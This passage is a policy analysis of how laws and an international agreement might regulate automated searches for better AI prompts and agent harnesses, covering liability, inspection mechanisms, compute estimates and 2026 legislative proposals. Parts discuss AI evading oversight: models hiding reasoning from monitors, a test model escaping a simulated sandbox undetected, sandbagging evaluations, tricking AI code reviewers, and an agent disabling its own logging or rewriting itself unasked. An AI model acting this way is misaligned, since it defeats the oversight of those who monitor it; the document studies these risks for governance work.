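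Suppose an AI laboratory has a model search for a better research agent, one that designs and runs machine-learning experiments. The application exemption does not apply, because the agent's purpose is to produce more capable AI. If the agent finds a more efficient way to train general-purpose models, that finding is restricted research under any reading of Article VIII. The search for the agent's harness is restricted only under the broader reading. If the laboratory promised never to train anything and used its agents only to design better agents, the whole process would be legal under the narrow reading. The research division would probably class such work as at least controlled, and the draft is most likely to place auditors at former AI companies.

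A deployed agent may also improve its own instructions without being asked. Suppose the billing agent can edit its notes and instructions as it works, as Prime Agent does, and writes down a planning method that makes it much better at every kind of task. The draft does not define "research", and it is hard to say that the phone company was conducting any. The reporting system for inadvertent discoveries fits this case best, but it depends on someone recognizing the discovery. No one at the company may ever read the planning method, since it may be buried in thousands of lines of notes about surcharges and refunds.

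In the last case, someone publishes a general optimizer as free software, as happened with DSPy. The optimizer has no specific application, so the exemption does not clearly cover it. It can be used to find an improved agent but does not contain one. The rule against publishing, teaching and hosting applies only to banned research, so whether it covers the optimizer depends on how the research division classifies it. A ban would affect the optimizer's author, the websites that host it, the universities that teach it and the companies that build it into products. It would not remove the copies that developers already have.

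These cases can all use the same loop and even the same code. They differ in what the loop improves, who started it and who receives the result, and a rule could assign responsibility based on any of these differences.

### Holding the operator responsible

The simplest rule would treat whatever an AI system finds as the work of the person or company running it. That person or company pays for the chips, sets the agent's permissions and usually chooses the score used to guide the search. Nobody would have to decide whether an agent can be a researcher, and the draft would need few changes, since Article IX already provides for penalties against organizations. Companies would also have a reason to limit what their agents can change and to record the changes.

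The rule works best where the operator's purpose is clear. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, by the blogger tsvibt, considers how a law could define an attempt to build artificial general intelligence. Courts already judge states of mind they can't observe directly, such as when they decide whether a killing was murder. In an automated search, the instructions and the metric are evidence of intent. They distinguish a laboratory that wants better research agents, and so scores them on machine-learning experiments, from a phone company that scores its agents on producing correct bills.

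The main difficulty is the agent that improves itself without being asked. If the law requires intent, nobody is responsible for the new planning method. If it does not, the phone company could be penalized for a discovery its staff could not realistically have noticed, and cautious firms might stop letting agents keep notes. Lawmakers could instead punish negligence, making a company liable only if it failed to take reasonable steps, such as limiting which of its own instructions an agent can edit.

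Responsibility is also hard to assign when several companies are involved. One may have trained the model, another may have written the harness and a third may own the servers, while the phone company supplies the task. The law would have to specify which of them counts as the operator, or each could blame the others.

### Restricting the result, whoever found it

A rule could also apply to the discovery itself. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted all data about producing atomic weapons unless the government decided otherwise. Under this "born secret" doctrine, information is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without access to government secrets. A similar rule for AI would cover a discovery whether it was made by a human researcher, a laboratory's search program or a billing agent. It would also give the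 reporting system in Article IX a clear purpose, since anyone who came across a restricted method would have to report it and keep it secret.

It is uncertain whether such a rule would survive in an American court. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech. Free speech may be a greater obstacle to restricting software, because in 1996 a federal court in California ruled that an encryption program's source code was protected speech.

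A more practical objection is that secrecy only helps if others cannot easily find the same thing. Someone with plans for a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build it, but a harness is usable as soon as it exists, and anyone with the optimizer, the model and a good set of test tasks can search for a similar one. Classifying one excellent prompt would do little if another search could find one nearly as good for less than the $86 that GEPA's six searches cost.

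The objection is weaker for rare discoveries. A method that took years of experiments to find, or that works across many models and tasks, might be worth keeping secret. A list of restricted harnesses would also stay relevant for longer if the agreement froze the models. But to list a harness, officials would have to establish that it gives a large and general gain. The experiments on unfamiliar games showed that this can be difficult even for researchers trying to measure it.

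### Banning the search

A ban on the search would apply before anyone had found anything dangerous. Officials would not have to judge thousands of prompts one by one, and no company could defend itself by saying it had not expected the result. The draft treats training the same way. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but no one can reliably predict this before training, so they limit the training itself. The outcome of a harness search is also hard to predict.

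However, lawmakers would have to define the banned activity, and an optimizer mostly just proposes changes, tests them and keeps the best. Engineers do the same when they tune a database or choose between two versions of a web page. A ban on every such loop would cover the billing assistant and much ordinary software testing. If the ban applied only to loops that run without a person, a company could avoid it by having an employee click "approve" after each round. tsvibt asks whether a law could ban "unbounded algorithmic search" and leaves the question open. Limiting the number of rounds would not solve the problem either, since APE's best prompts usually came from the first round.

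Lawmakers might do better to define restricted searches by what they optimize for. They could ban automated searches that score candidates on AI research or on a broad set of general abilities, which would cover the laboratory's research agent but not the customer service prompt for billing. A company could still optimize an agent for general software engineering and then use it to write training code, so the boundary would need regular revision. Some proposals from 2026, including the Khanna bill in the US Congress, take this more direct approach to automated AI research.

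### Leaving the search free

The remaining option is to treat harness searches as ordinary software work and rely on the limits on training. Scher and colleagues' draft, which excludes prompting from its definitions, points in this direction, as does the EU's decision to spare firms that make small modifications. Many of the measured gains from harness searches are small or do not carry over to new tasks. Regulating millions of developers to prevent such gains would be expensive and would take inspectors away from large training runs, which are easier to find and probably more dangerous.

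But a few gains, such as the one in *Schema*, are very large, and an agreement to prevent superintelligence has to account for these as well as typical ones. Leaving the search unrestricted would also permit the laboratory's research agent, whose discoveries could reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. By the time anyone measured that reduction, the method might already have spread.

The draft also lacks a good fallback if a harness makes an existing model dangerous. In their notes on Article XIII, Scher and colleagues say the technical body should watch for new prompting methods that make an old AI perform much better. But the article provides for tests only on models from declared training runs, which excludes the 50 to 100 large models that predate the agreement. The body could respond to a worrying result by lowering the training thresholds, but this would not affect existing models.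 States would then have to control how people run those models, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures than their limits on training.

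## 2026: what inspectors could detect

Any rule about harness searches needs a way to detect them. Scher's 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions catalogs 28 mechanisms governments could use to check on each other, from rewards for whistleblowers to software that reads what AI systems write. It leaves open which research an agreement would ban. Scher describes the paper as early work, and several of the mechanisms would need a lot of engineering before anyone could use them.

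Scher considers three possible violators: a government with a secret project, a known AI company that generally obeys the law, and researchers with few resources who may act out of ideology. The paper groups the mechanisms by where inspectors would look, but the table below groups them by the evidence they depend on, because a harness search can leave detailed computer records but no human witness.

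| Inspectors depend on | Mechanisms | What they could learn about a harness search |
|---|---|---|
| People who know and tell | Whistleblowers, interviews, lie detection, sting operations, signed statements from staff, registration of research plans, review before publication, teaching researchers the rules, orders from leaders to comply | That someone ordered a search, and for what purpose |
| Watching people and workplaces | Intelligence on known suspects, intelligence to find unknown ones, search warrants, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, secured offices | Who started a search, and what files it left behind |
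| Records of AI systems and chips | AI review of code, recordkeeping, tests for unexplained capability gains, review of training methods, review of training data, monitoring of inference content, classification of chip activity, limiting chips to approved models | The search itself, if inspectors can see its code or text |
| Control of chip production | Monitoring of chip design tools, monitoring of chip factories | Nothing, since a search uses existing chips |
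| Keeping capabilities from spreading | Preventing the development of models that can do AI research, preventing their spread, securing algorithms and data | Nothing directly, but fewer people would have a model good enough to run a search |

### When a person knows about the search

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as a US program does by giving people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the government collects. That program has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

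Whistleblowing could work well against a laboratory that runs a search for a better research agent. People have to approve the budget, choose the tasks and the metric, and deploy the winning agent, and any of them could report the search. Inspectors could also uncover these facts through interviews.

Signed statements are a weaker mechanism, in which five or more employees from different divisions would regularly declare that their organization has no restricted research under way or planned. Scher notes that this is cheap but would not stop a highly competent violator. When research is automated, signed statements can also fail at an honest company. If nobody has noticed the general planning method in the billing agent's notes, five managers at the phone company could sign in good faith and be wrong. A lie detector would not help, because they would believe what they signed.

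High-risk organizations could also have to register their research plans in advance. Scher points out that the results of research are hard to predict, but the developer of a harness search chooses the target model, the tasks and the metric before the search begins. An official who reads that a search will score agents on machine-learning experiments knows enough to ask questions. Registration mainly prevents accidents, and it makes a later claim of ignorance less believable.

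Resident auditors would give inspectors more information. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI company could learn which teams use the most computing power and what they are trying to build. However, a search that rewrites an agent's code sixty times overnight produces more text than one auditor can read, so the auditor would need software to help review it.

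### AI researchers in place of human ones

Mechanisms that depend on people work best when few people can do the research. Scher expects AI systems to conduct a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. This would make verification harder, Scher argues, because anyone with the weights can copy an AI system that does research, and such a system is considerably harder to find than a person, especially if the model is small enough for consumer hardware. But in Scher's view it would also make verification easier in one way, because intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than intensive monitoring of people.

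Few countries would let foreign inspectors read everything a scientist writes, but they might let them read an AI agent's logs, which is closer to ordinary computer security. The logs are also more complete than a human researcher's records, because an agent has to issue a written command for every file it opens and every experiment it runs, while a scientist can develop an idea without writing it down.

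But inspectors only get these logs if they know where the agent is running. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. As long as AI research needs human experts, a secret project has to involve people who might talk. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, it needs only chips. Monitoring would then be easier only at known laboratories, and secret projects would be harder to find.

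### Half of the innovations needed fewer than eight chips

A secret data center for research could be small. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in the first stage of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. He estimated the computing power used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. About half of the innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. A cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would also have allowed about half of them. Scher writes that eight H100s are more than an average consumer owns but few enough to be effectively undetectable.

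The experiments that introduced the transformer took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations on one machine with eight older-model chips. Nine of the 36 innovations were more efficient ways of doing the same calculations, so they took a negligible number of operations, although some still needed many chips for testing.

These figures leave out failed and unpublished experiments, so the researchers used more computation than they show. Barnett adds that they could probably have managed with less if they had needed to. Among the innovations that required significant computation, the number of operations has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that trend continued, a typical one would take $10^{24}$ operations by 2028, and a cap on experiments would then slow research more.

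Inspectors could also look for large experiments. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so according to Scher, anyone who wants to advance the best models eventually has to run bigger tests, which are easier to detect. But a harness search tests each candidate on the finished model, so it doesn't need a larger training run to show that the idea still works at full scale.

### How much compute a search uses

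Barnett's study covers only training methods. The cost of a harness search follows from the rule that inference takes about two operations per weight for each token. Suppose a developer optimizes a prompt for a model with 8 billion weights, about the size of the one in GEPA's comparison with reinforcement learning. The search uses 1,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, or $10^7$ tokens in all:

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^7 = 1.6 \times 10^{17}$$

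The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require approval for training runs above $10^{22}$ operations. This search is about 60,000 times smaller than that threshold and 250 times smaller than the experiments behind the transformer. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations. At the same speed, a single H100 would finish the search in less than three minutes, though the real time would be longer because inference usually uses a chip less efficiently.

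A large search on a frontier model uses far more. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so suppose one uses 400 billion weights for each token. A laboratory tests 200 harnesses on 100 long tasks each, and each rollout takes 500,000 tokens. That makes $10^{10}$ tokens and

$$2 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{10} = 8 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. This is 50,000 times as much as the small search and still slightly below the threshold for approval. At a price of $5 per million tokens, it would cost $50,000, a bit more than twice the cost of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run. A search several times larger would pass $10^{22}$, but the threshold applies only to training, so the laboratory would still not need approval.

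Lowering the threshold and extending it to inference would not solve the problem, because a limit low enough to catch the small search would also catch a great deal of ordinary use. If the phone company's assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day at 10,000 tokens each, it uses 50 times as much computation every day as the search did. Inspectors could tell the two apart only by examining the content to see what the model is working on.

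### Telling a search from ordinary use

The draft agreement relies on a difference between training and inference. Scher and colleagues explain that, with 2025 methods, chips have to exchange data much faster during training than during inference. Inspectors could therefore connect the chips with slow cables, which would let a company serve its customers but prevent it from training a large model. A harness search is a form of inference, so it would still run over those cables.

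Scher and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this approach. They write that it is "much easier to verify whether a new AI is being created" than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. They also warn that the longer capabilities advance before an agreement, the more expensive it becomes to check how people use their chips, and that checking might become impossible.

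Physical measurements would add little. Scher describes software that classifies what a chip is doing from its power draw, its memory use and the identity of its user, much as cloud companies detect unauthorized cryptocurrency mining. Such software might distinguish training from inference, but a harness search and a busy AI help desk are both inference and could look nearly the same.

Inspectors could learn much more by monitoring the content of inference, using classifiers that would read the prompts, the tool use and the model's output. A simple search has a recognizable pattern in which the same 50 billing questions recur under slightly different instructions, and a proposer receives the failures and suggests changes. Engineers who test ordinary software produce a similar pattern, so the repetition alone proves little. The tasks are better evidence, because a classifier that reads them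 should usually be able to tell whether a company is scoring its agents on refunds or on machine-learning experiments.

AI companies already run classifiers to detect people who want help with biological weapons. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list of prohibited uses, but very difficult to prove to outside inspectors that the monitoring covers everything. Users or models might also disguise what they are doing. Because inference takes relatively few chips, inspectors would have to monitor nearly every cluster capable of running the model to be confident.

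As a partial answer, an earlier report by Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), suggests keeping a model's weights inside a few highly secure data centers and monitoring those closely. This could work for a company's unreleased models, but not for models whose weights are already public. The draft agreement also lets owners keep clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues chose that limit with training in mind, because such a cluster would need two years to reach the $10^{24}$ operations at which the ban begins. They also expected smaller clusters to be increasingly hard to find. The limit makes sense for training, but clusters within it can still run a lot of inference.

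### Reading the code

At a known laboratory, AI-assisted code review is probably the best way to detect a harness search. An AI system would screen all of the laboratory's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and report only what matters for compliance. Prompts, tools and optimizers are text or code, so the system could read the metric, the proposed edits and the scores. It could also keep up with an agent that changes its own code every night.

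Optimizers tend to keep good records for their own use. For example, an inspector with the right to request records could reconstruct the whole search from Meta-Harness's folder of past attempts. Such a folder would also help show whether the search was aimed at AI research in general or at one application.

Scher argues that code review is difficult because inspectors would have to confirm every time that it covers the right code, and would have to trust the AI reviewer. Someone might trick the reviewer, or it might lack the skill to recognize restricted research or try to sabotage the inspection. Even a reliable reviewer could not easily tell from the code how much a new harness matters.

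Another mechanism that Scher finds especially valuable is reviewing the code of training runs. A group might develop a new training method on a small secret cluster, but it would want a much larger one to get the full benefit. Inspectors would be watching the largest clusters and could check each run there for undeclared methods. They would have no such later chance to catch a better harness.

This review could still limit the damage from an automated research agent. If inspectors missed the search that produced the agent, they might still catch an attempt at a large run using a training method the agent had invented.

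Inspectors could also test models for unexplained gains. If an agreement has stopped research and large training runs, a sudden improvement in a model's performance would suggest a violation. To detect a harness search this way, inspectors would have to test the model in the harness its owner uses, since the weights alone would perform as before. If the score went up, they would still have to work out whether the cause was a new harness, secret training or chance. Scher treats such results only as grounds for further investigation, partly because researchers cannot yet predict how much a given change in development will improve a model.

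### Approving models and harnesses

Another of Scher's mechanisms would prevent chips from running any model capable of restricted research. Scher leans toward listing approved models rather than banned ones, because officials cannot easily rule out that a model has this ability. To get a model onto the list, a developer might filter its training data, remove knowledge from the finished model or train it to refuse research requests. None of these methods is reliable yet. The technology for restricting the chips is also unproven, and the most similar existing technology, copy protection on films and software, has a poor record.

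A related mechanism would stop developers from creating such models at all. Scher suggests, for example, capping computer code at 5 percent of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set limit on tests of AI research. The tests would probably include attempts to bring out the model's full ability, but nobody can currently establish an upper bound on what a model can do.

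Harness searches make that problem worse. Suppose officials approve a model because it scores 20 percent on a test of AI research, well below a limit of 40. A year later, someone finds a harness in which it scores 60. The weights have not changed, so every chip would still correctly report that it was running an approved model. The jump of more than 75 points on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that no reasonable margin at approval would always keep a model below the limit.

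One proposal would require approval for harnesses as well. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that invites criticism, gives examples of rules that rival governments might agree on. Developers would have to report both models and harnesses, and an AI system would need approval before anyone used it, even inside the company that built it. An independent body would keep a hash of each version, which is a short code calculated from a file. The hash does not reveal the file's contents, but changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. Inspectors could therefore check that a company was using the harness it had registered.

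This would catch the unauthorized harness in the example above, but it would also flag nearly every other change to a harness. When the phone company adds a line explaining that credits are negative amounts, its harness gets a new hash and needs a new approval. An agent like Prime Agent, which edits its notes and procedures as it works, might need several approvals a day.

Officials could instead approve limits on what may change. They might prohibit changes to the billing agent's tools, permissions and main loop but let it write anything in its notes. That would permit most useful edits, but also the general planning method. Approving every version seems practical only for a few very capable agents, such as those that AI companies use for their own research.

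Approval also doesn't control what people do with an approved system. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats the secret use of approved models for banned purposes as the hardest violation to detect. A general coding agent in an approved harness can fix a phone company's website or search for a better research agent. Inspectors would still need to see at least some of the content to tell these uses apart.

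### The cost to privacy

To monitor inference content, inspectors' software has to read conversations that may include medical questions, legal advice, trade secrets and phone bills. Much of what an AI system reads and writes is about people, which weakens the argument that people will object less to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that secrets could leak. Whistleblower programs carry little of this risk.

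Automation could make inspections less intrusive. Scher suggests that software could do the first review and involve a person only when necessary. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a more detailed design for countries that do not trust each other. Devices on a data center's network would record its traffic, but inspectors would receive only hashes. They could later pick random samples, and the operator would have to enter the original records into an isolated computer. That computer would return an answer in a format both sides had agreed on, and the confidential data would never leave the building. The system would work with existing AI chips, and its target cost is below 10 percent of that of the hardware it monitors.

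Random sampling suits harness searches because they involve so many similar runs. If inspectors check a share $s$ of all records, chosen at random, and a search has left $n$ records, the chance that they pick at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

If a search uses 1,000 rollouts, inspectors who check a random one in 1,000 records have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one rollout from it. If they check one in 100, they are almost certain to see one. Inspectors would not have to read most conversations, and a government that tried to keep a violation secret would be taking a large risk.

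This calculation assumes that the software can recognize a single rollout as part of a restricted search, which may be difficult when the rollout looks like an ordinary task. The software would also raise false alarms. If it checked a million records a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, there would be 1,000 false alarms a day, and each might require someone to read a stranger's conversation. False alarms can do more serious damage between rival governments. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence. It recommends that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

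### Reasoning that models no longer write down

All content monitoring assumes that the text reveals what the AI system is doing. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence that this assumption is becoming less true. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its output and other evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests of unreleased models, several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

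The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the institute's main figures on how hard a math problem models could solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

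In another test, a monitor saw only a model's actions as it tried to escape a simulated sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

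OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links these changes to ordinary AI development. Models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, and reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. The researchers call their two measures imperfect, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

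Hidden reasoning is probably a smaller obstacle to detecting harness searches than to detecting other AI research. A better prompt or tool has no effect until it is written as text or code, so inspectors can find the edit even if the proposer never recorded the reason for it. The search also has to test its candidates, which leaves a record of every rollout. By contrast, an agent could work out much of a new training algorithm in hidden reasoning, although it would also eventually have to write code and run experiments.

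Without an agent's written reasoning, inspectors would lose evidence of an edit's purpose. If a billing agent's reasoning shows that it expected an edit to improve its performance on every kind of task, the company had some warning. The effect may not be obvious from the edit alone. For example, nobody could have told from reading AutoPrompt's best prompt for film reviews that it would work. This matters most for a rule that punishes negligence, since officials would need to show what the company could have noticed.

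Models that recognize tests are a problem for inspectors who look for unexplained gains. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test. This does not mean that it held back, but a model that did could falsely reassure inspectors with a low score that hides an improvement.

The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against behavior that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. A search with thousands of recorded rollouts should fall into that category if it runs where inspectors can see it. The researchers have seen no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse on its own.

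## 2026: proposals aimed at automated research itself

The draft agreement of 2025 depended on tracking people, and Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading AI companies had around 5,000 technical staff. In August 2026, Anthropic, one of those companies, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform. Inspectors cannot monitor agents by asking about their employment plans, or deter them with the threat of prison. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 therefore target automated AI research regardless of who or what carries it out.

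### A quarter of the work at Anthropic

The number of agents comes from KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story about figures Anthropic released in September. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from about 1 percent early in the year. Claude worked with people on more than 90 percent of the research and did none of it fully autonomously.

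Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using a scale from Epoch AI. The result depends on how a rater distinguishes leading from helping, and a company's own models are not ideal judges of how much they contributed. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

The company's software also screens every action its agents take. That month it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Similar screening could help enforce a rule against a particular kind of research, if someone can define that research well enough for software to recognize it.

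Research also requires judgment about what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of this at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. All these figures come from Anthropic. Relying on company data is typical in this field, and *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on what companies choose to release.

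### METR's estimate of the acceleration

The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

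Their main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The estimate varies with the method. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump, with the Mythos models, and an otherwise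 unchanged rate, but the unreleased models rule out that reading.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust.

A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In this model, capability is the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add. If compute keeps growing at its old rate $c$ while total progress doubles, the rate of algorithmic progress must rise from $a$ to

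$$a' = 2(a + c) - c = 2a + c$$

If $c$ is between $a/2$ and $a$, algorithmic progress is 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. But better algorithms require experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the speedup in labor must be the square of the speedup in algorithms. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 for labor, and raises this to about 10 because the easier ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12.

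With the 1.4 figure instead, the same steps give a labor speedup of only about 3, before adjusting for harder ideas. Even that would matter for a treaty that tracks researchers, because each monitored employee would account for much more research than before.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In a report on the letter, the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) counts more than 1,300 signatures and identifies three claims behind the request: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and having the option to pace it is a good response.

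The letter would not restrict any search, because it calls only for the means to slow automated development later. It does not define automated development, which would seem to include a laboratory's search for a better research agent but not a phone company's search for a billing prompt. That distinction would be useful only if the new tools could detect it, and tools that measured only training would miss both searches.

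### The Institute for Progress: name the activity, then set a threshold

IFP finds the most support for the first claim. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23 percent. The other two claims rest more on qualitative arguments, but IFP considers the risks serious enough to prepare for.

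IFP proposes a more precise definition of "pacing". Officials would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff from those activities to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. AI progress could still be much faster than it is today.

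This approach could cover a harness search, since an activity does not have to involve training to go on the list. The phone company's search would probably not be restricted, because IFP wants more resources for new applications. The laboratory's research agent is a much better candidate for the list. However, IFP has not decided what the list should contain, or whether to define activities by their speed or by the capability they aim to improve.

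A threshold based on speed would probably miss most individual searches. In IFP's most worrying scenario, a jump in capabilities as large as Claude Mythos's happens every week or even every day. A harness search can finish in hours, so it could in principle produce improvements that often, but most measured gains have been limited to particular tasks. A threshold based on purpose could apply before the first search finished.

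The plan to redirect resources also has a possible loophole. IFP would encourage companies to use more of their computing power for inference, meaning service to customers and new applications. But a harness search is also inference, so a laboratory could stop a large training run, move the chips to a search for a better research agent, and accurately report that it had shifted resources from training to inference. To prevent this, officials would need to check what the inference was used for.

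### Two bills in Congress

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or can destroy humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence issues safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release.

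For harness searches, the most important part is a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", one of which is the capacity to modify their own functions. Read literally, this covers much software already in use, because almost any coding agent can modify its own functions if its code is in a folder it can edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine did so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The new department could define the term more narrowly, but the summary wording refers to a capacity, so an agent could fall under the ban even if it never modifies itself.

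The wording would also make the same model legal in one harness and illegal in another. A model that can only answer questions cannot change its functions, but it might be able to once a developer adds a tool for editing files. The phone company's prompt search probably falls outside the ban even on a literal reading, because a separate optimizer changes the assistant's prompt.

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act aims more directly at self-improvement. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes the bill based on CNBC's report about a summary Khanna had shared. It would ban models that recursively self-improve, as well as models that alter, "on their own", their basic goals or the controls meant to contain them or shut them down. Both bans would stay in force until the government had safeguards in place and a new agency had approved the activity.

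The second part could cover a harness more clearly than the first, because containment and shutdown controls are usually part of the code around the model, which a harness search edits. A search that changes only how the agent finds relevant files would not change those controls.

The bill would also need to define "on their own." An engineer starts most searches and chooses the metric, even if nobody reads the edits. If that counts as human control, a laboratory could still let an agent rewrite itself for weeks. If human control requires a person to approve every edit, the bill would restrict many ordinary optimizers.

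Khanna's bill would also make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards, logging or containment systems. If an agent disabled its own logging, prosecutors would have to show what an employee had done, unless the bill also made the company responsible for its agents' actions.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Whether Khanna's bill applies to a harness may depend on what "model" means. If it means only the weights, an agent that edits its own code has not improved its model. Zelikman and colleagues used this narrow meaning when they declined to call STOP full recursive self-improvement. If "model" means the whole system, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents are much closer to what the bill would ban.

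Anthropic uses the term in a stronger sense. The Decoder reports that in the company's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, only the supply of computing power limits the pace of progress. This definition is useful for describing a possible future, but a law that used it would apply very late.

Anthropic's safety policy has an earlier threshold, based on results. According to Cotra, it applies when the company observes or expects overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, if AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, though METR agrees that catastrophic risks from those models were low. In an amended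 securities filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the policy's threshold because of what it expects from future models.

The table applies these definitions to three searches. The answers are readings of short descriptions, and a full legal text could change them.

| Definition | Search for a billing prompt | Billing agent that edits its own notes | Research agent that rewrites its own harness |
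|---|---|---|---|
| Can modify its own functions | Probably no | Yes, if notes count as functions | Yes |
| Recursively self-improves, where "model" means the weights | No | No | No, until it trains a model |
| Recursively self-improves, where "model" means the whole system | No | Only if its edits help it make better edits | Yes, if the gains build on each other |
| Progress doubles because of AI | No | No | Only if it contributes enough to overall progress |

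The third definition gives the most sensible answers, but it is hard to apply. Researchers needed controlled experiments to show that hyperagents had become better at improving agents, and an official would have to show the same about a private company's system. The last definition avoids this problem because it does not depend on the method. A better harness can raise an index of benchmark scores, as better weights can, if someone tests the model in that harness. But the index covers a whole company over many months, so an official could not use it to decide which search to stop.

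### A wait before the next model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for frontier laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Laboratories would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

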